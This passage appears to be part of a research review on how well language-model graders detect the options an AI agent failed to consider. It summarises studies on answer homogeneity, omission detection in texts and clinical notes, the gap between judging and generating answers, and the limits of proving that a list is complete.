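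More direct evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. If models' ideas are as alike as these scores suggest, a grader will tend to overlook the same alternatives as the agent, even if a different company built the grader.

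*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style, so they score fairly high even when their ideas differ. In the original study's data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, since the original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

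The count of ideas in the re-analysis is the more useful part for grading. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the answers contained 37 different comparisons in all. This mix of one very common idea and many rare ones is the pattern that lowers a grader's score most in the arithmetic above.

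The rare comparisons came mostly from answers that offered several metaphors, although the request was for one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared in a single-metaphor answer. The river appeared in 85% of the single-metaphor answers, so ten drawn at random would all use it about one time in five. A grader may therefore find fewer missing options by naming the best one ten times than by writing a long list. The evidence is indirect, because five of the 15 models gave most of the answers with several metaphors, and those models may simply have had more varied ideas.

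Rewording the request also had a limited effect, making models repeat the most common idea less often without clearly adding new ones. The researchers tried five alternative wordings across 12 topics, including one that told the model to work out what most models would write and do something else. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, a measure that gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

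Choosing the river as a metaphor has no consequences, so it differs from making a decision. People might also choose the river most of the time. Neither study had a usable set of human answers to compare against, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

### Options the agent has already seen

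Some missed options don't have to be imagined, because the agent has already seen them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, agents doing command-line tasks came across a planted solution in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was wider in AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. There, agents saw help text describing a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of runs but used the command in at most 6.3%.

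The three models in that study were well behind today's best. More reasoning helped on the command-line tasks, where one model's use of the solution rose from 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting to 37% at its highest. It made almost no difference on AppWorld.

If an option appeared in the output of the agent's commands and the agent didn't use it, a grader can find the miss by reading that output, so its recall could be much higher than on options that appear nowhere. But the grader may overlook these options too, because it is also a language model reading a long record while focused on another task. When the researchers put the solution directly in the agent's instructions, agents used it far more often. Telling the grader explicitly to look for options the agent saw but didn't use may therefore help, though the study didn't test graders.

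### Good options that the grader does not know

A short list can also make a grader too harsh. A better supply agent might find the six-month extension, worth 70, and choose it. If the grader's list lacks such extensions and it treats them as something suppliers refuse, it may value the choice at 45. Switching, at 55, then looks best, and the grader gives the agent a regret of 10 when the true regret is zero. It may also dismiss the extension as filler and lower the agent's score for considering too few options.

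*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that a grader that sees only the material in its prompt has to fall back on its prior assumptions, and may penalise a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar. The agents most at risk are those that find options the grader would have missed, which is what the alternatives criterion is meant to encourage.

Some evidence suggests that models undervalue options written by people. Choi and colleagues had people and 15 models choose among four options in each dilemma, two of them added by either humans or GPT-5. People picked an added option 60% of the time when humans had written it and 62% when GPT-5 had. The models did so 41% and 82% of the time. The human- and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so part of the gap may come from the dilemmas, and the researchers don't claim that authorship caused it.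 Still, people showed almost no gap on the same two groups of dilemmas. A grader that preferred model-like options would favour agents that produce options similar to its own.

### Letting the grader look for evidence

The remedy that You and colleagues describe is to let the grader investigate before it reaches a verdict. It can search documents, run code or inspect the system the agent worked on, and use each result to decide what to check next. For the supply agent, it could read the contract and the company's correspondence to see whether the supplier grants extensions. This mainly improves the valuing step and protects agents whose good ideas are unfamiliar to the grader.

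Searching can also raise recall. A grader with access to the disk agent's server could list the largest folders and see that old logs fill half the disk, without having to think of log files first. The server may have changed since the decision, so the developer would need to have saved a copy at the time. The grader should see only records that the agent could have opened.

So far, graders that run their own checks have not consistently outscored graders that only reason about the material they receive. You et al. compared five checking graders with three non-checking ones. On RM-Bench, where the grader must pick the better of two answers, the best checking grader scored 83.7% and the best non-checking grader 73.9%. But the other four checking graders scored between 50% and 67%, below all three non-checking graders. On JudgeBench, a similar test with harder questions, the best scores were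 66.7% with checking and 67.7% without. The graders used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Both tests also supply the two answers and never require the grader to propose a third, so they provide little evidence about whether graders can find missing options.

Each extra check takes time and money, which matters most when a developer needs millions of scores for training. Checking also adds new ways to fail. The grader may check the wrong claim, retrieve a poor source or misread a result, and then give a verdict that looks well supported. A web page or file may contain text written to manipulate the grader. The grader also has to choose where to look. If it treats the full disk as a shortage of hardware, it may research server prices without ever opening the folder of logs.

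## Asking whether anything is missing, and checking named items instead

The simplest way to grade the alternatives criterion is to show a grader the agent's record and ask whether a worthwhile option is missing. Researchers have tested language models on an easier version of this question, using texts they had deleted something from.

### Measuring detection

Such a test starts with a complete text. The researcher deletes a known item from a copy and keeps the original for comparison. A developer could test a grader of decisions in the same way. Suppose a supply agent considers a three-year renewal, a rival supplier and a six-month extension, and chooses the extension. The developer copies the record, removes every mention of the rival supplier from the copy, and has the grader judge each version separately.

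The detection rate is the share of texts with a deletion that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact texts that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a grader that fails every agent detects 100% of omissions. If a share $q$ of all texts have an omission, and the grader has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then the share of its flags that are correct is

$$P(\text{omission}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}$$

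If one text in ten has an omission, and the grader flags 40% of those and 30% of the rest, only 13% of its flags are correct. That is barely better than the 10% it would get by flagging texts at random.

Researchers also measure paired discrimination, the chance that the grader gives a text with an omission a lower score than the intact version of the same text. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5. This measure shows whether the grader's scores carry any information about the omission. But a developer grading a real agent has no intact version to compare with, so the measure may overstate how useful the grader is in practice.

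### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines. Having both versions makes the task about as easy as it can be, and an ordinary file-comparison program can do it perfectly.

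They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists) with precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that copies out the whole poem has perfect recall but very low precision, so it scores badly. The abstract cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 69.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher in the full results, at 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

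Models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when the researchers deleted lines instead.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When they put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A grader can't use this remedy, because it would have to find the gap before it could place the marker. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a grader may have more trouble when the agent missed only one option.

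Some later results are much better. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. It scored only 44.7% on code changes, almost entirely because of false alarms. It listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but it named 13 lines on average when fewer than four were missing, and only 28.8% of the lines it listed were missing. A more generic prompt doubled the length of the lists and cut the score to 23.4%. The researchers' first attempt went considerably worse, and they got these results after splitting the work into smaller batches and rerunning some of them.

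In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and describe performance on deletions as far from the maximum. On legal documents, extra reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly didn't help Gemini. All these models are now well behind the best, and AbsenceBench's leaderboard page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first in June 2026.

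### Omissions in clinical notes

A grader of decisions has no complete version to compare with, and a study of medical notes comes closer to that situation. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation, often leave things out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a model that reads the transcript and the note can detect these omissions.

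The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one version lacks a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy. In the other 202, one version has something added or altered. They could not use doctors' own notes as the complete versions, because all 98 they checked differed materially from their transcripts. Instead, they extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match, and then deleted one fact. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. In most of the failures, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

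The main experiment compared eight grader designs, one for each combination of three choices. Some graders checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. Each grader gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times with the results combined.

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, so the worst design performed at chance and the best was not far above it. Results on single notes were no better. The yes-or-no graders that checked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also flagged 32% of the intact ones.

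Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the open question. Running the best design eight times instead of once raised its paired discrimination from 0.585 to 0.634. They also used software to rewrite prompts and keep the versions that scored better, but the gains disappeared on notes the software had not used. A change of wording did help a grader already in commercial use, whose prompt included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, with false alarms steady at 12%.

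### Listing the facts first

The grader did better when it first listed what should be in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step drops weak facts and rates the rest by importance. The grader then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes.

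The second way uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them one by one. This prompt came from the automatic rewriting and had performed badly when the model had no room to reason. With room to reason, the model caught 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This method costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. But it returns only a score, while the separate steps name the missing fact.

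The last column of this table applies the formula above, assuming that one note in ten has an omission.

| Method | Detection | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes-or-no verdict, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% | 13% |
| Open question, score from 0 to 10, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Commercial grader told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 19% |
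| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 50% |
| List and check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |

A pass from either list method is only weak evidence that a note has no omissions. If 10% of all notes have an omission, 7% to 8% of the notes that pass still have one.

Giving the grader a list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset with 131 omissions, a grader that gave one overall score reached a paired discrimination of 0.57. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63. A grader that had to give a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.79. More reasoning also helped the overall-score grader, but with the list and more reasoning together it reached only 0.70.

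Detection also depends on how the software combines the verdicts. With about 38 facts on a list, one missing fact barely changes the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. Averaging over a list of options would likewise make a serious omission harder to detect.

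### How far the clinical results reach

Both list methods still miss most omissions. In 57 cases, the note repeated the deleted fact in another section, and the separate steps caught none of these omissions while the single prompt caught 4. These are probably the least harmful omissions, because a doctor reading the whole note might still find the fact.

False-alarm rates rose to 22% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt when Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes instead of the artificial notes. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones, and some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that an earlier review missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

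The evidence against the open question is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested all eight designs on one family of GPT models, without reasoning and with a short limit on answers. When they gave one of these prompts to a Gemini model, it caught 19% to 21% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 1% to 4% of intact notes, which is close to the results from the separate steps. That model could not run with reasoning switched off, so either the model or the reasoning may explain the difference. The Gemini model was still much better with added or altered content, with paired discrimination of about 0.95, compared with 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions for the two prompts tested.

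Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and their method's separate steps resemble the way they built the test, which may favour the method. But a cruder list method with different prompts had similar paired discrimination. A physician who is one of the paper's authors also reviewed ten notes on which their method and an ordinary grader disagreed, without being told which verdict came from which, and sided with their method every time.

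### When the grader finds a fault and the score ignores it

A grader may notice a problem that the final score doesn't reflect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic quality check caught two of them (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, the check caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

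Most of the failure in these figures came from how the developers had set up the check, rather than from the grader overlooking things. The grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so the grader had no suitable place to record a mistake in the customer's basket. Of its 114 notes about baskets or order confirmations, it put 113 under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail decision didn't use the rubric. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

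The same thing could happen to the supply agent. A grader might write that the agent should have asked for an extension, but if the rubric has no item for alternatives, the grader may record the comment under an item such as thoroughness, or not record it at all. This failure occurs at the scoring step, so a model that generates more options won't fix it.

### People and the pruned fault tree

Human reviewers miss things too. When Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently check 80 of the ordering conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. But omissions may not be especially hard for people to catch. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of other errors.

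People have trouble judging how much a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and other named causes, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch, and those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems".

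Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three, so the second group should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They only had to estimate the share of failures the diagram left out, without naming the causes.

Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, attribute much of the error to availability, the tendency to underestimate causes that don't come to mind easily. A person reading the disk agent's comparison of three sensible options might similarly assume that little else was worth considering. These experiments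 don't show whether language models do the same.

### Why missed options are harder to find

In the clinical study, the grader had a transcript that contained every missing fact. Listing those facts is a reading task, and models are good at it. On 27 consultations for which people had already written down the facts, the study's extraction method recovered 646 of 650. But no document lists the options that were open to the disk agent or the supply agent.

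The difference in recall greatly affects detection. The separate-step method caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, using a list that probably included nearly all of them. If a grader of decisions did the later steps equally well but was no better than the agent at thinking of options, it might list only 18% of the agent's misses, as in the earlier example. It would then catch about 7% of them.

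False alarms are also harder to avoid with an agent's record, which properly leaves out far more than a clinical note does. A quotation from the transcript supports each fact on the clinical list, but there is no similar check against invented options. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes for missing less important facts as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes often leave such facts out.

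The separate check of each item is the easiest part of the method to carry over. Once the grader or a developer has listed a six-month extension from the supplier as an option, the grader can tell from the record whether the agent considered asking for it. If the grader makes the list, it can do so before reading the agent's record, just as the clinical method listed facts before the grader saw the note. That at least keeps the agent's options from shaping the list.

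Testing such a grader is harder too, because nobody can be sure that an intact record is complete. The supply agent, for example, weighed the renewal, the rival supplier and the extension, and the developer treats its record as the intact twin. But the company might also have been able to share a contract with another buyer on better terms. If so, a grader that flags this option is right, but the test counts a false alarm. A researcher in the clinical study could settle such a dispute by checking the transcript, whereas the developer has to find out whether another buyer would have agreed.

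## Why judging an option is easier than knowing none is missing

A grader that would never have thought of the six-month extension can often judge it well once somebody mentions it. It can read the current contract, estimate the price and compare the extension with switching to the rival supplier. Researchers use the term "generator–verifier gap" for the difference between how well a model judges a given answer and how well it produces one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect a positive gap in fields such as mathematics and games, where finding a solution can take long reasoning but checking one is easier.

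The alternatives criterion involves three tasks. Judging means deciding whether a named option was open to the agent and better than the one it chose. Listing means naming the good options unprompted. Ruling out means establishing that no good option is missing. The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between listing and judging. A grader that gives full marks for alternatives is also ruling out missing options, and being good at judging doesn't make it good at ruling out.

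### What naming an option can prove

Anyone can support the claim that a better option exists by naming it. If a grader writes that the supply agent should have asked for a six-month extension, a developer can check that claim against the contract and the correspondence. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about software in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a model points to a suspected bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

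There is usually no short proof that no better option exists. Rejecting 50 options doesn't prove it, because the fifty-first might be better. The general method is to check everything the agent could have done, but nobody has a complete list of those actions for a company and its supplier.

If the grader knows that no option can be worth more than $U$, it can bound the missed-option regret without finding the missed option. The regret is at most $U - v(c)$, where $v(c)$ is the value of the agent's choice. Suppose the larger disk costs $10 a month, takes minutes to set up and solves the problem completely. Deleting the log files would have been free, but no option could have saved the company much more than $10 a month, so the grader can treat any miss as minor without thinking of the log files. It can't do this for the supply agent, because there is no obvious limit on what a better contract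 might be worth.

### Evidence that judging is easier

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the solver must try many candidates, though anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Proofs are harder to check because the checker has to follow every step.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs, and each model then checked its own work. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps accurately than it had written correctly.

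That comparison is a low bar. A model that gets 60% of its steps right and then approves every step also agrees with the experts 60% of the time, so it has to catch only a few errors to score higher at judging than at solving. Balanced accuracy across all the proofs is more informative, since random guessing gets 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and Llama 3.3 70B only 54.3%. The weaker models approved nearly everything, and Llama's published scores imply that it caught about one wrong step in ten. Models that were better at solving such problems generally ranked higher, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some solving ability.

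In one of the errors, Claude Sonnet 4 had split a problem into cases and left some out. A weaker model approved the step, but the human experts noticed the gap. The cases in a proof have to cover every possible value, so a reader has something definite to check the list against.

Other research shows how far apart judging and producing can be. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a way of using a language model as a judge without asking it for a verdict. The model's score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

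$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the model writing that answer before training, $\pi$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The score depends only on the ratio. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves wrong answers about where they were, the model ranks the correct answer higher but will practically never write it. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

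One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. After training, a small model ranked a real cycle above a false one 99.3% of the time on new networks. It never wrote a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

Every network in that test contained a cycle, so the model never had to recognise a network without one. A single route proves that a cycle exists, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every network without one, and most computer scientists believe there isn't any.

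### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

The gap is not fixed for a given model. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, and gaps in taste, where a reader recognises good writing without being able to produce it. Thinking of options probably involves both recall and computation, so the paper's results on facts are relevant but not conclusive.

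Researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. With enough exposure to the facts, this gap usually closed, though it persisted in one small model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

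Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. This gap between recalling and judging nearly disappeared for well-documented facts such as recent share prices, because the models could do both. For old lottery numbers, they could often do neither. More reasoning did not close the gap. If options behave like facts, a grader may list the standard remedies for a full disk about as well as it judges them, and be poor at both for an unusual problem.

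A grader may also misjudge whether a named option is feasible because it still accepts outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but also continued to accept the old one. A grader with the same problem might accept an extension on terms that the supplier withdrew last year, then penalize the agent for not considering it.

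### Whether checking is easier in general

In the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. People who hold this rule often think of problems such as solving equations or guessing a password. These belong to a class called NP, which is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. This is easy to do in one line, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

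One commenter replied that a checker doesn't have to handle every program, because it can refuse one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem in logic and ask for another. Another pointed out that people who oversee AI have to check the particular plan they are given, and that the counterexample matters only if that plan was easier to produce than to check. A third objected that Wentworth had changed the claim, since checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. Others answered that a producer can stay within the part of a problem it understands, while a checker has to handle whatever it is given.

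A grader can judge alternatives better by refusing a record and asking again if the agent can return something easier to check. A developer could require the disk agent to list the sizes of all the top-level folders along with its options. If the sizes add up to the whole disk, the grader can confirm that no large folder is missing from the list of things to delete. The total doesn't show whether the agent overlooked another kind of remedy, such as storing new data elsewhere. The supply agent has no comparable total to check against, and a grader that refused every record without a proof of completeness would fail almost every agent.

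### Judging and listing the same set

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of the three tasks, using sets whose members the researchers knew. It gave models 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule, such as containing a double letter or having at least eight letters. In the judging task, the model decided whether one word satisfied the rule, and in the listing task, it wrote out all the words that did. The model was shown the words in both tasks, so it never had to think of any. A second version used lists of whole numbers with rules such as being even or prime.

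The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Words, listing | Words, judging | Numbers, listing | Numbers, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Models of every size scored higher at judging than at listing. Larger models listed better, but the gap between the two scores on words stayed at 0.29 from 14B to 72B. Two Llama models also scored higher at judging, by smaller margins. Rewording the request raised the 14B model's listing score on words slightly, to 0.57 at best.

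The models could state the rules accurately. When Chen and colleagues asked three of them to write the rule as a short program and then ran it on the words, the results scored at least 0.98. The models had trouble picking out the whole set in one pass. The 72B model scored 0.71 when it labelled all 15 words yes or no in a single reply and 0.72 when it judged each word in a separate call. Both scores were far above its score for a free list, so asking for a verdict on every item worked better, as it did with the clinical notes.

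Reasoning removed most of this gap. The figures above come from models that answered without reasoning first. On the word lists, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and reduced its gap from 0.26 to 0.01. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.08 to 0.04. This is probably because a model that reasons can apply the rule to one word at a time and then copy out the results.

The results were less clear-cut for computer programs. Chen and colleagues asked models to write a set of tests from a description of what a program should do. The tests effectively define which programs are correct. The four Qwen models judged individual programs well, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.90 on one benchmark, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. Most of the faulty tests expected the wrong output. Some checked for requirements that the description never mentioned, such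 as an error message for badly formed input.

Reasoning cut the gap for Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 on 80 of these problems. For GPT-5.1 the gap rose from 0.31 to 0.44, though with so few problems the rise could be due to chance. A program's description doesn't contain a rule that the model can apply to each candidate in turn. Neither does the supply agent's task, so this mixed result may be a better guide to decisions than the near-perfect one on word lists.

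Chen and colleagues also cite an opposing finding that models were better at writing individual test checks than at judging whether existing checks were correct. They argue that the two findings are compatible because writing one good check is much easier than defining a complete set.

### Reviewing a list with something missing

Another experiment is closer to grading the options an agent considered. The reviewer saw a definition and a list of words meant to match it, and could remove words or add new ones. Some lists matched WordNet, a large dictionary database that groups words by meaning. Others had two wrong words added or two right ones removed.

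| Reviewer | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The 7B and 14B models added words, but rarely the missing ones. The 72B model restored more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to lists that already matched the dictionary. Some of those additions may have been good, because WordNet leaves out real synonyms, but the increase is too large to treat the higher restoration rate as a simple improvement. A grader that behaved like this would identify more of the options an agent really missed, but it would also penalize many more agents for omitting options that weren't worthwhile.

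Chen and colleagues then repeated the review with GPT-5.1, partly to see whether vague word meanings were to blame. This time they included the lists with letter rules, where all 15 candidate words were in view and the reviewer only had to scan them. GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the correct lists. It caught 94% of the wrong entries but also removed something from 64% of the correct lists. After subtracting the false-alarm rate from the success rate in each case, the researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 caught wrong entries better than its false alarms would explain. They could not show the same for missing words.

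Subtracting false alarms is hard on the reviewer, because it must name the exact missing word to get credit, while adding any word to a correct list counts as a false alarm. The net figure therefore probably understates how well GPT-5.1 found omissions. But the same handicap applies to wrong entries, and GPT-5.1 still did better on those than on omissions.

Repeated review can therefore make a list shorter without making it more complete. If reviewers remove entries that look wrong and nobody adds the missing ones, precision rises but recall does not change. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school-testing system where models wrote the answer keys. An automatic evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. The evaluator repeated its fail verdict on such questions only a quarter of the time, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

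### Why more checking doesn't settle it

Even a reviewer that could instantly and correctly judge any candidate it named couldn't establish that a list is complete. It would have time to name only some of the candidates outside the list, and it wouldn't know how many good ones there should be.

Suppose two situations differ only in whether $x$, a candidate the reviewer never names, is good. The reviewer receives the same answers in both, so it must give the same verdict in both. If the list is otherwise complete, "nothing is missing" is true only if $x$ is bad, and the reviewer can't tell whether it is.

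A grader might check 50 remedies for the full disk and get a correct result each time. If it never checks the log files, its evidence is the same whether they fill half the disk or none of it. The same is true of human reviewers. Either can notice a missing option, but failing to notice one never proves that none is missing.

A reviewer who knows that there are ten good answers and sees only eight of them can tell that two are missing, but it still has to find them. Random checks can also show that missing good candidates are rare. If 300 candidates drawn at random all turn out to be bad, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest are good. But among 10,000 candidates, there could still be up to about 100 good ones, and an agent may have needed only one. There is also no obvious way to draw a random sample from everything a company might do.

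A natural response is to have the model write many lists, combine them, and use its better judgment to throw out the bad entries. Chen and colleagues tried this with ten lists per question. Let $R$ be the share of good answers that appear in at least one list, and $\pi_f$ the share of the entries kept by the filter that are good. The final score can't exceed

$$F_1 \le \frac{2R\,\pi_f}{R+\pi_f}$$

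because the filter can't restore anything that all ten lists left out. For the 14B model, the combined lists contained 52% of the good answers, so even a perfect filter could not have raised its score above 0.69. The real filter was far from perfect. Only 17% of what it kept was good, and the final score was 0.21, compared with 0.19 for a single list. The other three sizes did slightly worse than with a single list. The models were poor at judging their own borderline suggestions, even though they had judged the researchers' examples fairly well.

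The caption labels these results as the word lists with letter rules, but the numbers fit the synonym task much better. Single lists scored 0.17 to 0.23, close to the models' synonym scores elsewhere in the paper. On the letter-rule task, the three larger models scored 0.41 to 0.48, and combining eight lists gave them 65% to 80% of the good answers. In these results, combining ten lists gave at most 55%.

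The difference affects how much we can conclude from the experiment. If the task was synonyms, the filter may have kept some real synonyms that WordNet lacks, in which case its precision would be better than it looks. That doubt applies less to the finding that ten lists together missed about half of the dictionary's answers. On the letter rules, 16 lists recovered 71% to 84% of the good words, but Chen and colleagues don't appear to have tested the filter there. Sampling and filtering may therefore work better when the model can judge its own suggestions reliably.

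### From word lists to decisions

These experiments used words, numbers and programs, and none of them asked a model to list the options open to an agent. Each word either belonged to the set or didn't, so a reviewer that misses four of eight synonyms has made four mistakes. Options differ in value, and an agent needs only one that is about as good as the best. If a grader misses four of eight good contracts but finds the best one, it may have made no mistake that matters.

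In other ways decisions are harder. On the letter rules, the models could see every candidate and still had trouble listing the good ones. The supply agent's grader has to think of the candidates first, and judging each one takes more than checking a word for a double letter. The experiments support the order of difficulty, with judging an option easiest and ruling out a missing one hardest, but their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of how well graders would perform on decisions.

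### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This is called inference to the best explanation. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* recounts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1989 objection that all the available theories may be false, in which case even someone excellent at comparing them will pick the best of a bad lot.

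Van Fraassen later restated the argument with three co-authors in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They point out that people can choose only between the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, people need the further premise that no explanation they failed to think of is as good. A grader that passes the supply agent because switching beats renewing relies on the same kind of premise, since that comparison is sound but leaves out the extension.

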